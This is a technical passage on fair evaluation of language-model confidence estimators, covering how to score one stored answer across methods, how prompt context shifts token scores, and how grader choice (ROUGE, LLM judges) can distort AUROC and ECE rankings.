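A comparison is unfair if the methods score different answers, even when their budgets are equal. Suppose an evaluator takes verbalized confidence from a prompt that asks for an answer and a probability, and a token score from a prompt that asks only for an answer. The model may write "1869" under the first prompt and "1859" under the second, so the two scores would describe different answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open-weight models the same questions under two such prompts, and the answers differed on about 60% of questions, counting any difference in wording.

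They therefore require that, when verbalized confidence is compared with token scores, every score and the correctness label refer to the same answer to the same question. This rule extends to every other estimator of whether an answer is right.

### One stored answer for every method

In practice, the evaluator generates once and scores many times:

1. Fix one prompt and one decoding setting, and generate one answer per question. Store the answer together with all the text before it, including the chat template, which is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's prompt.
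2. Extract the answer with a fixed rule. If extraction fails, drop that question for every method and report how many questions this removed.
3. Grade the stored answer once, and use that label for every estimator.
4. Apply each estimator to the stored answer.

Each method scores the stored answer differently. For a token score, the evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the stored answer and records the probability of each answer token (forced decoding). For P(True) or a follow-up request for a confidence, the evaluator includes the stored answer in the new prompt. A probe takes the hidden state at the stored answer's last token. Sampling consistency needs new samples, but its score should be the share of them that agree with the stored answer, even when another answer is more common.

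*Beyond Calibration* (2026) follows this order. The model solves a problem under a prompt that doesn't mention confidence, and the evaluator stores the answer. The model then sees the problem and its stored answer in a new prompt and gives the probability that the answer is correct. Grading against reference solutions happens separately.

If the model states its confidence in the same reply as its answer, the evaluator has to use the answer from that reply as the stored answer. Otherwise the evaluator must give the model an existing answer to rate, which could change the confidence it states. Kim and Kang tested for this effect by putting each model's own answer back into the reply and letting the model write only the probability. The mean confidence changed by at most 0.022 for any model and dataset, and about 97% of individual values stayed the same.

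A less obvious way to break the rule is to compute the token score on the dataset's reference answer but keep the label of the model's own answer. Kim and Kang did this deliberately, and the token score's average AUROC rose in every prompt they tried. A model that gives the reference a high probability has usually answered correctly, so the reference carries information about the label. Users don't have the reference answer, so they can't get this gain in deployment.

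### The same answer in three contexts

Even when the answer is fixed, its token probabilities depend on the text before it, which Kim and Kang call the scoring context. They measured the effect of this context using five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, or cells, had 734 to 1,155 questions. The models answered in free text, without seeing the multiple-choice options.

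Kim and Kang used one prompt to ask each model for its best short guess and the probability that the guess was right. They stored the guess as the answer and used the probability as the verbalized score. They then computed the length-normalized token score of the stored answer in three contexts. The table gives averages over the 20 cells.

| Context | Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
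|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The prompt is the question followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer slot | The prompt is the question; the reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Guess slot | The prompt asks for a guess and a probability; the reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Verbalized confidence and the answers did not change, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702 and its ECE at 0.433. Its AUROC is 0.134 higher than the token score's in the bare context and 0.055 lower in the guess slot, where the model produced the answer. An evaluator could publish either result with the same models, questions, answers and labels.

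Moving from the bare context to the guess slot shifted the AUROC gap between the two methods by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's average size in the bare context (0.145). For ECE, the average shift was 0.287 and the average gap was 0.304. The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 17 of the 20 cells for AUROC and 19 for ECE. Under each metric, the better method changed in 8 cells, counting only changes where the intervals identify a better method in both contexts.

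The token score's calibration changes with the context, even though its average ECE is almost the same in all three. In the bare context, the score's mean was below the model's accuracy in 18 cells, and in the guess slot it was above accuracy in all 20. These errors happen to be about the same size on average. Because they are in opposite directions, the better context for calibration depends on how accurate the model is. The guess slot gave the better ECE in eight of the ten cells with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of the cells with accuracy below 0.5.

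Recalibration can't fix this either. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so its rise in all 20 cells means that the context reorders the answers. A recalibration map fitted in one context also fails in the other. Kim and Kang fitted maps by isotonic regression, which allows any non-decreasing curve, and measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome. Maps fitted and used in the same context gave Brier scores of 0.17 to 0.20. Applying a map in the other context raised the Brier score by 0.12 to 0.15.

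The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and about as large when models stated confidence from 0 to 100. It was smaller in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 cells there. The shift mostly disappeared when models saw the options and answered with a letter, where the AUROC shift averaged 0.043 and the better method never changed. The result therefore applies best to short free-text answers from instruction-tuned models. Kim and Kang did not test long answers, closed models or models that reason before they answer.

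### The instruction matters more than the request for confidence

Of the three contexts, only the guess slot includes a request for a probability, so that request could be the cause. To check, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in stages and computed the token score's AUROC at each stage, with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" opening the reply.

| Prompt | Reply opens with "Answer:" | Reply opens with "Guess:" |
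|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Adds an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt with the probability request removed | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the gain comes from telling the model to give only a short guess. In the right-hand column, asking for a probability changes AUROC by only 0.002. Each phrase's contribution depends on the order of the edits, but the short-guess instruction makes the largest difference in both columns.

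This is probably because token scores also reflect uncertainty about wording, and a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. An instruction to give only the answer removes much of this variation, so the scores depend more on the answer itself. This would also explain why the instruction had little effect on multiple-choice prompts, which already ask for a single letter.

"We used a prompt without a confidence request" doesn't describe a baseline well enough. That description fits both the answer slot and the prompt with the short-guess instruction, yet the better method differed between them in four cells under ECE and three under AUROC, again counting only clear flips.

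### Why no context is neutral

A prompt that favours neither method is hard to find because a model chooses its answer in one context. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the chosen answer tends to score highly in that context and lower in others. Kim and Kang compared two answers from the same model to each question, one produced by the confidence prompt and one by the short-guess instruction. The answer from the confidence prompt scored 0.187 higher on average in the guess slot, but the difference was only 0.008 in the bare context.

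Token scores from the bare context rank answers little better than chance, so it isn't a fair baseline even though it treats the two answers almost equally. When Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with the answers from the short-guess instruction, the token score had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the guess slot and 0.573 in the bare context. For both sets of answers, the token score did best in the prompt that generated them.

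Published studies don't agree on a context. Kim and Kang examined twelve that compare verbalized confidence with some probability-based score, covering fifteen methods in all. For eleven methods, the paper stated the context fully. Six of these used a prompt without a confidence request and five used a prompt with one. (The fifteen include P(True) and sampling methods as well as token scores.)

One of the twelve, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), found that token probabilities matched correctness better than the words "certain" and "uncertain" did, by 73% to 45% for Llama 2 7B. The single prompt asked for an answer of one or a few words followed by a statement of certainty, a context that suits the token score. The token score also used labels, because Ni and colleagues chose its cut-off on a fifth of the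 data. Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched correctness 70% of the time. The comparison is valid for that prompt and that use of labels, but it gives little reason to expect the same winner when the prompt is a bare question.

Kim and Kang list what to report, based on their results. The right-hand column gives the evidence from their experiments for each item.

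| Choice | What to report | Effect when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding that produced the answer | An answer scores 0.187 higher in its own prompt than a rival answer does |
| Scored answer | That score and label both use the model's answer | Scoring the reference flips the better AUROC in 4 to 7 cells |
| Scoring context | The full prompt with its chat template, and where the answer starts | Gap moves by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC |
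| Token aggregation | How token probabilities combine into one score | Gap moves by 0.05 to 0.06 in ECE and 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC |
| Correctness rule | The rule and the answer format | Exact match moves the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context and 0.005 in the guess slot |
| Metrics | A ranking measure beside ECE | The two can favour different methods |
| ECE estimator | The formula and its bins | Gap moves by at most 0.027 on average |
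| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | 13 apparent AUROC flips, of which 8 are clear |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording | Another correct form of the answer changes stated confidence by 0.114 |

### Scores from before and after the answer

Some estimators predict whether the model will get a question right before it generates an answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) puts two known methods in this group. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", reads the chance of success from an extra output added to the model. The other method runs probes on hidden states before generation starts. P(True) and most verbalized confidence instead score an answer that already exists.

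*CALIBER* (2026) states the difference as two conditional probabilities. Let *x* be the question, *z* the model's reasoning, *ŷ* its answer, and *c* equal 1 if the answer is right. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

A score computed after the answer can use everything a before-answer score can, plus the reasoning and the answer. Ranking the two together is unfair because random decoding limits how well any before-answer score can do.

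Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question in one half of a test correctly and a 40% chance in the other half, and the evaluator draws one response per question. The ideal before-answer score is 0.8 for the easier half and 0.4 for the harder half. Two thirds of the right responses come from the easier questions, but only a quarter of the wrong ones do. A random right response therefore scores higher than a random wrong one with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.50 and ties with it with probability 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.42. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.71. No before-answer estimator can do better on these questions, while an after-answer estimator could reach 1, so an AUROC of 0.70 would be close to the best possible for a before-answer estimator but mediocre for an after-answer one.

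In theory, the limit disappears under greedy decoding, because the question then determines the answer. But a before-answer estimator still has to predict the answer, which an after-answer estimator can read.

Measured differences are often smaller than one might expect from this limit. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that open and closed models stated before and after answering, with 1,800 samples per domain. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings, but mostly by modest margins. The gains were largest in mathematics, perhaps because working through a problem shows how hard it is.

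Before-answer scores are much faster to compute. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) timed a small network that predicts confidence from hidden states. The network took 25 to 44 milliseconds when it ran on the question alone, and tens to hundreds of seconds when it had to wait for the full response. Only the question-only version is fast enough for a system that must decide whether to send a question to a more expensive model. The two kinds of score therefore belong in separate tables. A before-answer score can still appear next to the after-answer ones as a labelled baseline, to show how much a method gains from seeing the answer.

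### Where semantic entropy fits

Semantic entropy doesn't fit neatly into either group. It needs sampled answers, so it isn't available early, but it gives one number per question, which doesn't depend on which answer the user will receive. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) describes entropy as the model's uncertainty about a prompt, independent of any one response. The evaluator chooses the response separately, often by greedy decoding.

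In the earlier case, seven of the ten samples were 1869, two were 1859 and one was 1871. The entropy is 0.80 whether the stored answer is 1869 or 1859. The share of samples that agree with the stored answer is 0.7 if that answer is 1869 and 0.2 if it is 1859. Both scores use the same ten samples, but only the agreement score follows the alignment rule.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) compared measures that score each response separately with measures that give one score to the whole question. When the target changed from the average accuracy on a question to the accuracy of each response, the response-level measures generally improved and the question-level measures stayed the same. An evaluator who includes only the question-level form of a sampling method may therefore underrate sampling.

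Question-level entropy can still help predict whether one answer is right. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) tested the original form with ten sampled answers per question and found that semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than ordinary entropy or word overlap on TriviaQA and CoQA. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that semantic entropy is then zero, although the answer might still have a low token score.

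A method can also combine the two levels. *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024) adds the greedy answer to the sampled set and measures how far the model's confidence in that answer departs from the distribution of meanings in the samples. A results table should mark each sampling method as question-level, response-level or mixed, because the label "sampling" could mean any of the three.

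### One response or expected accuracy

So far the target has been the correctness of one stored answer. Sometimes the user cares about something else, namely how often the model would answer a question correctly over many attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the first target response calibration and agreement with the second capability calibration. For a question *x*, the second target is the expected accuracy

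$$\mu(x) = P\bigl(C(x,\hat{y}) = 1\bigr), \qquad \hat{y} \text{ drawn from the model's answers to } x$$

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues estimate it by drawing 100 responses and taking the share that are right.

For a score *s* that depends only on the question, the two Brier losses differ by a simple amount:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

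The left side is the expected loss against a single response. The first term on the right is the loss against expected accuracy, and the second is the variance of correctness, which no question-level score can reduce.

When a table includes scores that depend on the response, the choice of target can change which estimator wins. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. One estimator always gives 0.7. Another inspects each response and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

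| Estimator | Loss against the single response | Loss against expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Perfect verdict on each response | 0 | 0.21 |

The verdict is perfect for deciding whether to show a particular answer, and the constant 0.7 is perfect for deciding how many attempts to make.

Yang and colleagues show the error that results from confusing the correctness of one response with μ, the chance that a response to the prompt is right. For 500 competition mathematics problems, they predicted pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* responses is right, which equals 1 − (1 − μ)<sup>*k*</sup>. They used either the known correctness of one response or the output of a trained probe. For Qwen3-8B at *k* = 64, the mean squared error was 0.154 with the known correctness and 0.013 with the probe. Known correctness did worse because one failure is weak evidence about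 whether any of 64 attempts will succeed. On a smaller set of harder problems, the probe's advantage was less consistent, and it sometimes did worse.

Among question-level estimators, the two targets should agree in the long run, because the term μ(1 − μ) is the same for all of them. With only one response per question, however, chance can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues simulated this for verbalized confidence, P(True) and a probe, in 21 combinations of model and dataset. In six, the best method under the single-response target could differ from the best method for expected accuracy. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 12.3% of draws on the mathematics problems and 6.0% on the harder set. Most of these reversals probably reflect noise in the labels, so drawing more responses per question would help.

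To predict expected accuracy, Yang and colleagues had to change the methods as well as the target. Their verbalized prompt is "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?", their P(True) question is whether the model is able to answer, and their probe takes only the question as input. All three estimate confidence before the model answers, so their results don't carry over to the usual after-answer versions with the same names. The probe was also trained on an unusually large number of labels. For TriviaQA, they used 7,473 questions with 100 graded responses each, although ten per question worked about as well.

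### Which context to use

An evaluator who scores a model's own answers can use the prompt that generated them. Scoring an answer the model didn't write is harder, and the substitute models that some users run beside a closed model normally have to do this. Kim and Kang tested it by asking models to rate answers they hadn't written. On average, models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct reference answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They stated less confidence in the correct answer in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in both answers in 46%.

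Wording made a larger difference than correctness. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed in the dataset. When Kim and Kang supplied that alternative form, the correct answer scored slightly below the plausible wrong one. On questions the models had got wrong, their own wrong answer also received 0.044 more confidence than another model's. A threshold that works on a model's own answers can therefore fail on answers from another source.

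The choice of context then follows from the decision that the score will serve:

- **No answer exists yet**, and the system must choose a model or a number of attempts. Use a before-answer score and test it against expected accuracy, under the same sampling settings as in deployment.
- **The model has answered, and the system must decide whether to show the answer.** Read the token score in the exact prompt that produced it, including the instructions, the chat template and any reasoning. Apply every other after-answer method to that same answer. Set thresholds and fit recalibration in this prompt, and repeat both if the prompt changes.
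- **The answer comes from another model or a person.** Fix the checking prompt and the format of the answers, then set the threshold on labelled answers from the same source.

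## Grading answers without favouring one method

Once every method scores the same stored answer, a grader has to label that answer right or wrong. Some grading mistakes help one estimator and hurt another. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used an automatic grader, but only 14 of those checked it against human labels.

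### One wrong label can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model gives six answers, three right and three wrong. Estimator A measures how far sampled answers agree. Estimator B is a raw sequence probability, which falls as answers get longer. The grader marks every long answer wrong, so it mislabels answer 3. (All numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Length | Truth | Grader's label | Estimator A | Estimator B |
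|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Right | Right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Short | Right | Right | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Long | Right | **Wrong** | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Short | Wrong | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the true labels, A orders eight of the nine pairs correctly and B seven, so their AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.78. The grader marks two answers right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs. A orders six of these correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. B is the worse estimator, but it orders all eight correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00, because both it and the grader penalise long answers.

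If the grader had instead mislabelled one of the three right answers at random, the average AUROCs would have been 0.79 for A and 0.71 for B. Both are too low, but the order is correct.

### When grading errors only add noise

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose also that, among answers of the same true correctness, the grader's errors are independent of the estimator's score. Their result then simplifies to

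$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

In the random version of the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.75, so every estimator keeps three quarters of its distance from 0.5. The factor is the same for all estimators, so the expected ranking stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is more than 1. The proof also assumes that no two scores tie, but the formula still holds if ties count as half. In a small test set, chance can still change the ranking.

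*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler factor, 1 − 2*p*, for a grader that flips each label with probability *p*. This matches the formula above when right and wrong answers are equally common. With 5% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77. If only one answer in ten is right, the same 5% lowers it to 0.70, because many of the answers labelled right are actually wrong. A low AUROC on a hard dataset may therefore be partly due to grading errors.

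The guarantee fails when the grader's errors are related to the estimator's score. If a grader tends to accept wrong answers that an estimator scores highly, or to reject right answers that the estimator scores low, the estimator's AUROC comes out too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. The estimator normally doesn't see the grader's labels, so something in the question or answer must affect both the score and the grader's errors. Length is one candidate. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another, since they lower token probabilities and reduce word overlap with the reference answer.

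ECE has no such guarantee even when the errors are independent. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An estimator gives half the answers a score of 0.95 and the other half 0.20, and both scores match the true accuracy. Under the grader's labels, accuracy in the two halves is 0.865 and 0.34, so the estimator's measured ECE is 0.11. A second estimator that gave scores of 0.865 and 0.34 would have a measured ECE of zero, although its true ECE is 0.11.

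### Seven graders on the same answers

Many graders count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

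If the reference is "1869", the answer "1869" has an F1 of 1. The answer "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.29. A grader with a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong, along with every other right answer of six or more words when the reference has only one.

Santilli and colleagues measured the effect of such rules on a comparison of eight estimators. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence. They then varied only the grader, choosing among seven:

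- three based on word overlap: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 score from SQuAD,
- two based on the similarity of embeddings: BERTScore and SentenceBERT,
- two based on a model's judgement: AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt.

A language model used in this last way is usually called a judge.

The ranking of the estimators changed with the grader. Two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or characters, were competitive with the real estimators under the overlap and embedding graders but came last under AlignScore and the judge.

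Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. AlignScore and the judge agreed most closely with the human labels and showed the least length bias. The recall form of ROUGE-L with a threshold of 1 came next. It ignores answer length by design, but a model can satisfy it by listing several candidates that include the right one. The other graders depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

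These results support using a judge for short factual questions, but the human check was narrow. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as the judge, so the check doesn't show how well the judge grades answers from Mistral or Falcon. The annotators were also told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their labels repeat any errors in the references.

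An estimator trained on a grader's labels, such as a probe, can learn that grader's mistakes and then be rewarded for repeating them when the same grader marks the test answers. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on the judge's labels and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall, and the relative performance of probes changed sharply between graders. An evaluator can check for this bias by marking the test answers with a grader that wasn't used in training.

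### How far scores fall without ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same comparison for hallucination detectors, which are confidence estimators with the sign reversed. The detectors scored answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The two graders were ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts without worked examples.

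| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states over samples) | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Answer length alone | **0.908** | 0.644 | **0.790** | 0.643 |

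Answer length beat every real detector for both models under ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy came first for both under the judge. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered all the Mistral scores but raised three of the Llama scores.

The largest fall for a real detector was on NQ-Open, where Mistral's perplexity went from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is the difference divided by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

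Accuracy figures help explain why Mistral's scores moved so much. Only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers counted as right under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under the judge. Most answers the judge accepted must therefore have failed the overlap test, probably because Mistral had put them in full sentences. An answer had to be short to pass, so length alone predicted the ROUGE-L label with an AUROC of 0.934. Another experiment showed this dependence on length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

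Five worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem by showing the models how short an answer should be. The average AUROC of answer length under ROUGE-L then fell to 0.865 for Mistral and 0.692 for Llama. BERTScore and BLEU would not have been better choices than ROUGE-L, since they matched the judge's labels even less well.

The evidence for the judge is limited. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The sample was deliberately concentrated on cases where the judge and ROUGE-L conflicted, so neither number is an overall agreement rate. The sample also didn't include Llama's answers or the other two datasets.

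Answer length still helped predict which answers the judge would mark correct. With worked examples in the prompt, length averaged 0.693 for Mistral, above perplexity at 0.635 and about the same as EigenScore at 0.694. Wrong answers were often longer, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact writes more to avoid stating it. Some of this pattern could also come from a remaining length bias in the judge, and distinguishing the two explanations would require human labels on a representative sample.

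### Poor graders can favour token scores

A grader's bias towards particular wordings matters especially when estimators differ in access. Ilia and Aziz provide the best evidence so far. They collected human labels for answers from two Llama and two Qwen models to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. This gave twelve cells of 100 questions each. They ranked seven estimators by AUROC under the human labels, then again under many automatic graders.

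They sorted the graders by F1 against the human labels, calling those above 0.7 good and those below 0.3 bad. The next table groups the twelve cells by the estimator that was truly best and shows the average rank the graders gave it.

| Truly best estimator | Cells | Rank under good graders | Rank under bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, raw or length-normalized | 3 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
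| Verbalized confidence | 3 | 1.4 to 2.3 | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| P(True) | 3 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Share of samples that don't contradict the answer | 3 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 5.2 to 6.3 |

Bad graders kept sequence probability near the top when it belonged there, but moved every other method that should have ranked first to the middle or bottom. Two of those methods need only text, so an evaluator with a bad grader could conclude that token probabilities are worth obtaining when a text-only method was better. The likely reason is that sequence probability and word overlap both depend on an answer's length and exact wording, although Ilia and Aziz do not test that explanation for this pattern.

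Even with good graders, the estimator that ranked first under human grading did not always come first. Ilia and Aziz found that a grader's F1 only roughly predicts how much it distorts the ranking. Two graders with the same number of errors can make them on different answers. The human ranking is also uncertain with only 100 questions per cell, so the pattern across cells is more reliable than any single rank.

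### Several judges instead of one

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a researcher can change an estimator's ranking by choosing the grader. For each estimator, they picked the grader under which it performed best and counted how often it then finished in the top three on question-answering tasks. The share of top-three finishes rose from 12% to 44% for perplexity, and from 31% to 56% even for an estimator that uses only the length of the answer.

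Ielanskyi and colleagues' first remedy is to use several judges with different prompts. The evaluator computes each estimator's AUROC under every judge and then averages the AUROCs; averaging the labels first would give a different result. With one judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC due to the choice of judge reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more than about ten reduced it only slightly further.

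Averaging over several judges requires several times as much grading, and it cannot remove an error that all the judges share, such as a popular misconception. Keeping only the answers on which all judges agree could favour some estimators, because those answers are probably the easier ones.

Another remedy is to choose tasks that a program can grade exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used code with unit tests and text that has to meet explicit constraints. This removes the judge and its biases, provided the tests are thorough. However, the results cover only code and constrained text. The best estimators differed between task types in their experiments, so the best one for code may not be the best for factual questions.

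These tasks also made it possible to test the judges against exact labels. On the constrained text, most judges' grades failed to reproduce the true ranking of estimators. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close. The judges compared each answer with a reference, but a valid answer could look nothing like it.

The same paper also proposes tests that need no correctness labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher on questions that have no answer, and another checks whether it rises as the evaluator shuffles more of the words in a passage. Both take little effort to run and are hard to bias through grading, but neither measures whether an estimator can identify wrong answers to ordinary questions, and an estimator that detects shuffled text well could still be useless for that.

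### Multiple-choice options as ready-made answers

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also avoids grading, but does so with multiple-choice questions. It removes the options from the prompt and inserts one at a time as if the model had written it. The estimator then scores each inserted answer. The dataset already marks which option is right, so the labels are exact and take no extra work.

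A token score uses the probabilities of the inserted words. For sampling consistency, the evaluator draws one set of normal samples from the model and measures how well each option agrees with them. Liu and colleagues ran twelve estimators this way on four models and five datasets.

For comparison, they also graded ordinary free-text answers on one of these datasets, QASC, by thresholding a judge's scores. The ranking of the six token-based and related methods depended on the threshold. TokenSAR was best at 0.5 and 0.7, but sequence likelihood was best at 0.9. The multiple-choice ranking of these six methods exactly matched the ranking at 0.9, so the two approaches can agree, but there was no human check that 0.9 was the right threshold.

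The main weakness is that the model did not write the answers. In Kim and Kang's test of supplied answers, stated confidence barely separated right from wrong. The wrong options may also be too easy to spot. One QASC question asks what climate is generally described in terms of, and one wrong option is "sand", which few models would produce themselves.

The method is also unfair to some kinds of estimator. Liu and colleagues warn that probes trained on a model's own answers may do systematically worse on inserted ones. The method can't evaluate question-level scores such as semantic entropy, because they give every option the same value. Liu and colleagues present the method as a complement to ordinary grading, and it works best as a second test for estimators that score individual answers.

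### Judges from the target model's family

A judge may share training data and misconceptions with a target model from the same family. If both have learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, the judge might accept that answer even though it contradicts the reference. The target would probably also state high confidence in the answer and repeat it across samples, so the judge's error would raise the measured AUROC of verbalized confidence, P(True) and sampling consistency. A judge that was equally likely to accept any of the target's wrong answers would do less harm, because its errors would mostly lower every AUROC.

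The risk of favouring one method is greatest when the same model works as both grader and estimator. Santilli and colleagues warn that its errors in the two roles are likely to be correlated. This overlap is easy to spot from the helper-model line of the budget sheet, and a model listed there should not grade the test.

A test for family bias has to separate it from ordinary differences in how hard answers are to grade. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two judges graded answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.

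| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 answers | J on Qwen 2.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The Gemma judge is much worse at grading Gemma answers in the first row, probably because Gemma 3's biology answers were hard to grade rather than because of family bias. Mistral Large has nearly the same gap in biology, and in mathematics the Gemma judge grades both models' answers about equally well. These results don't rule out family bias, particularly because J combines two kinds of error and leniency would mainly increase one of them, the acceptance of wrong answers. They do show that a judge's quality on one model's answers doesn't reliably predict its quality on another's.

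An evaluator can look for family bias by giving the same answers to a judge from the target model's family and a judge from outside it. The evaluator then checks whether the family judge accepts more of the answers that people marked wrong, and whether the extra answers it accepts have high confidence scores.

### Auditing the grader

The choice of grader depends on the task.

| Task | Grader | What to check |
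|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter or giving a number | Exact match after a fixed extraction rule | Answers that the rule fails to extract |
| Code | Unit tests | Wrong programs that pass |
| Text with explicit constraints | A program that tests each constraint | Constraints that it misses |
| Short factual answers | A judge that sees the reference | Long answers and unusual wordings |
| Open-ended answers | People, or a judge with a large human check | Valid answers unlike the reference |

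Exact match is a poor way to grade free-text answers because its effect on a comparison can depend heavily on the prompt, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiments.

Any grader that relies on overlap, similarity or a judge then needs an audit:

1. **Draw a stratified sample.** With two model families, two bands of answer length and the grader's two labels, there are eight groups. Fifty answers from each make 400. Overall figures must weight each group by its share of the full test set.
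2. **Collect human labels.** The annotators should not see the grader's label or any confidence score. At least two people should label part of the sample, because some questions have no clear answer. In Ilia and Aziz's data, agreement between two annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 on one set of TriviaQA answers and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.
3. **Report both kinds of error** for each model family and length band. If the error rate is 10%, fifty answers give a standard error of about four percentage points, so the audit can find a large difference between groups but will miss a small one.
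4. **Test for shared bias.** Among the answers that people call right, compare each estimator's scores for those the grader accepted and those it rejected. If an estimator scores the rejected ones much lower, the grader is flattering it. Do the same for the answers that people call wrong, where higher scores for the accepted ones are the warning sign.
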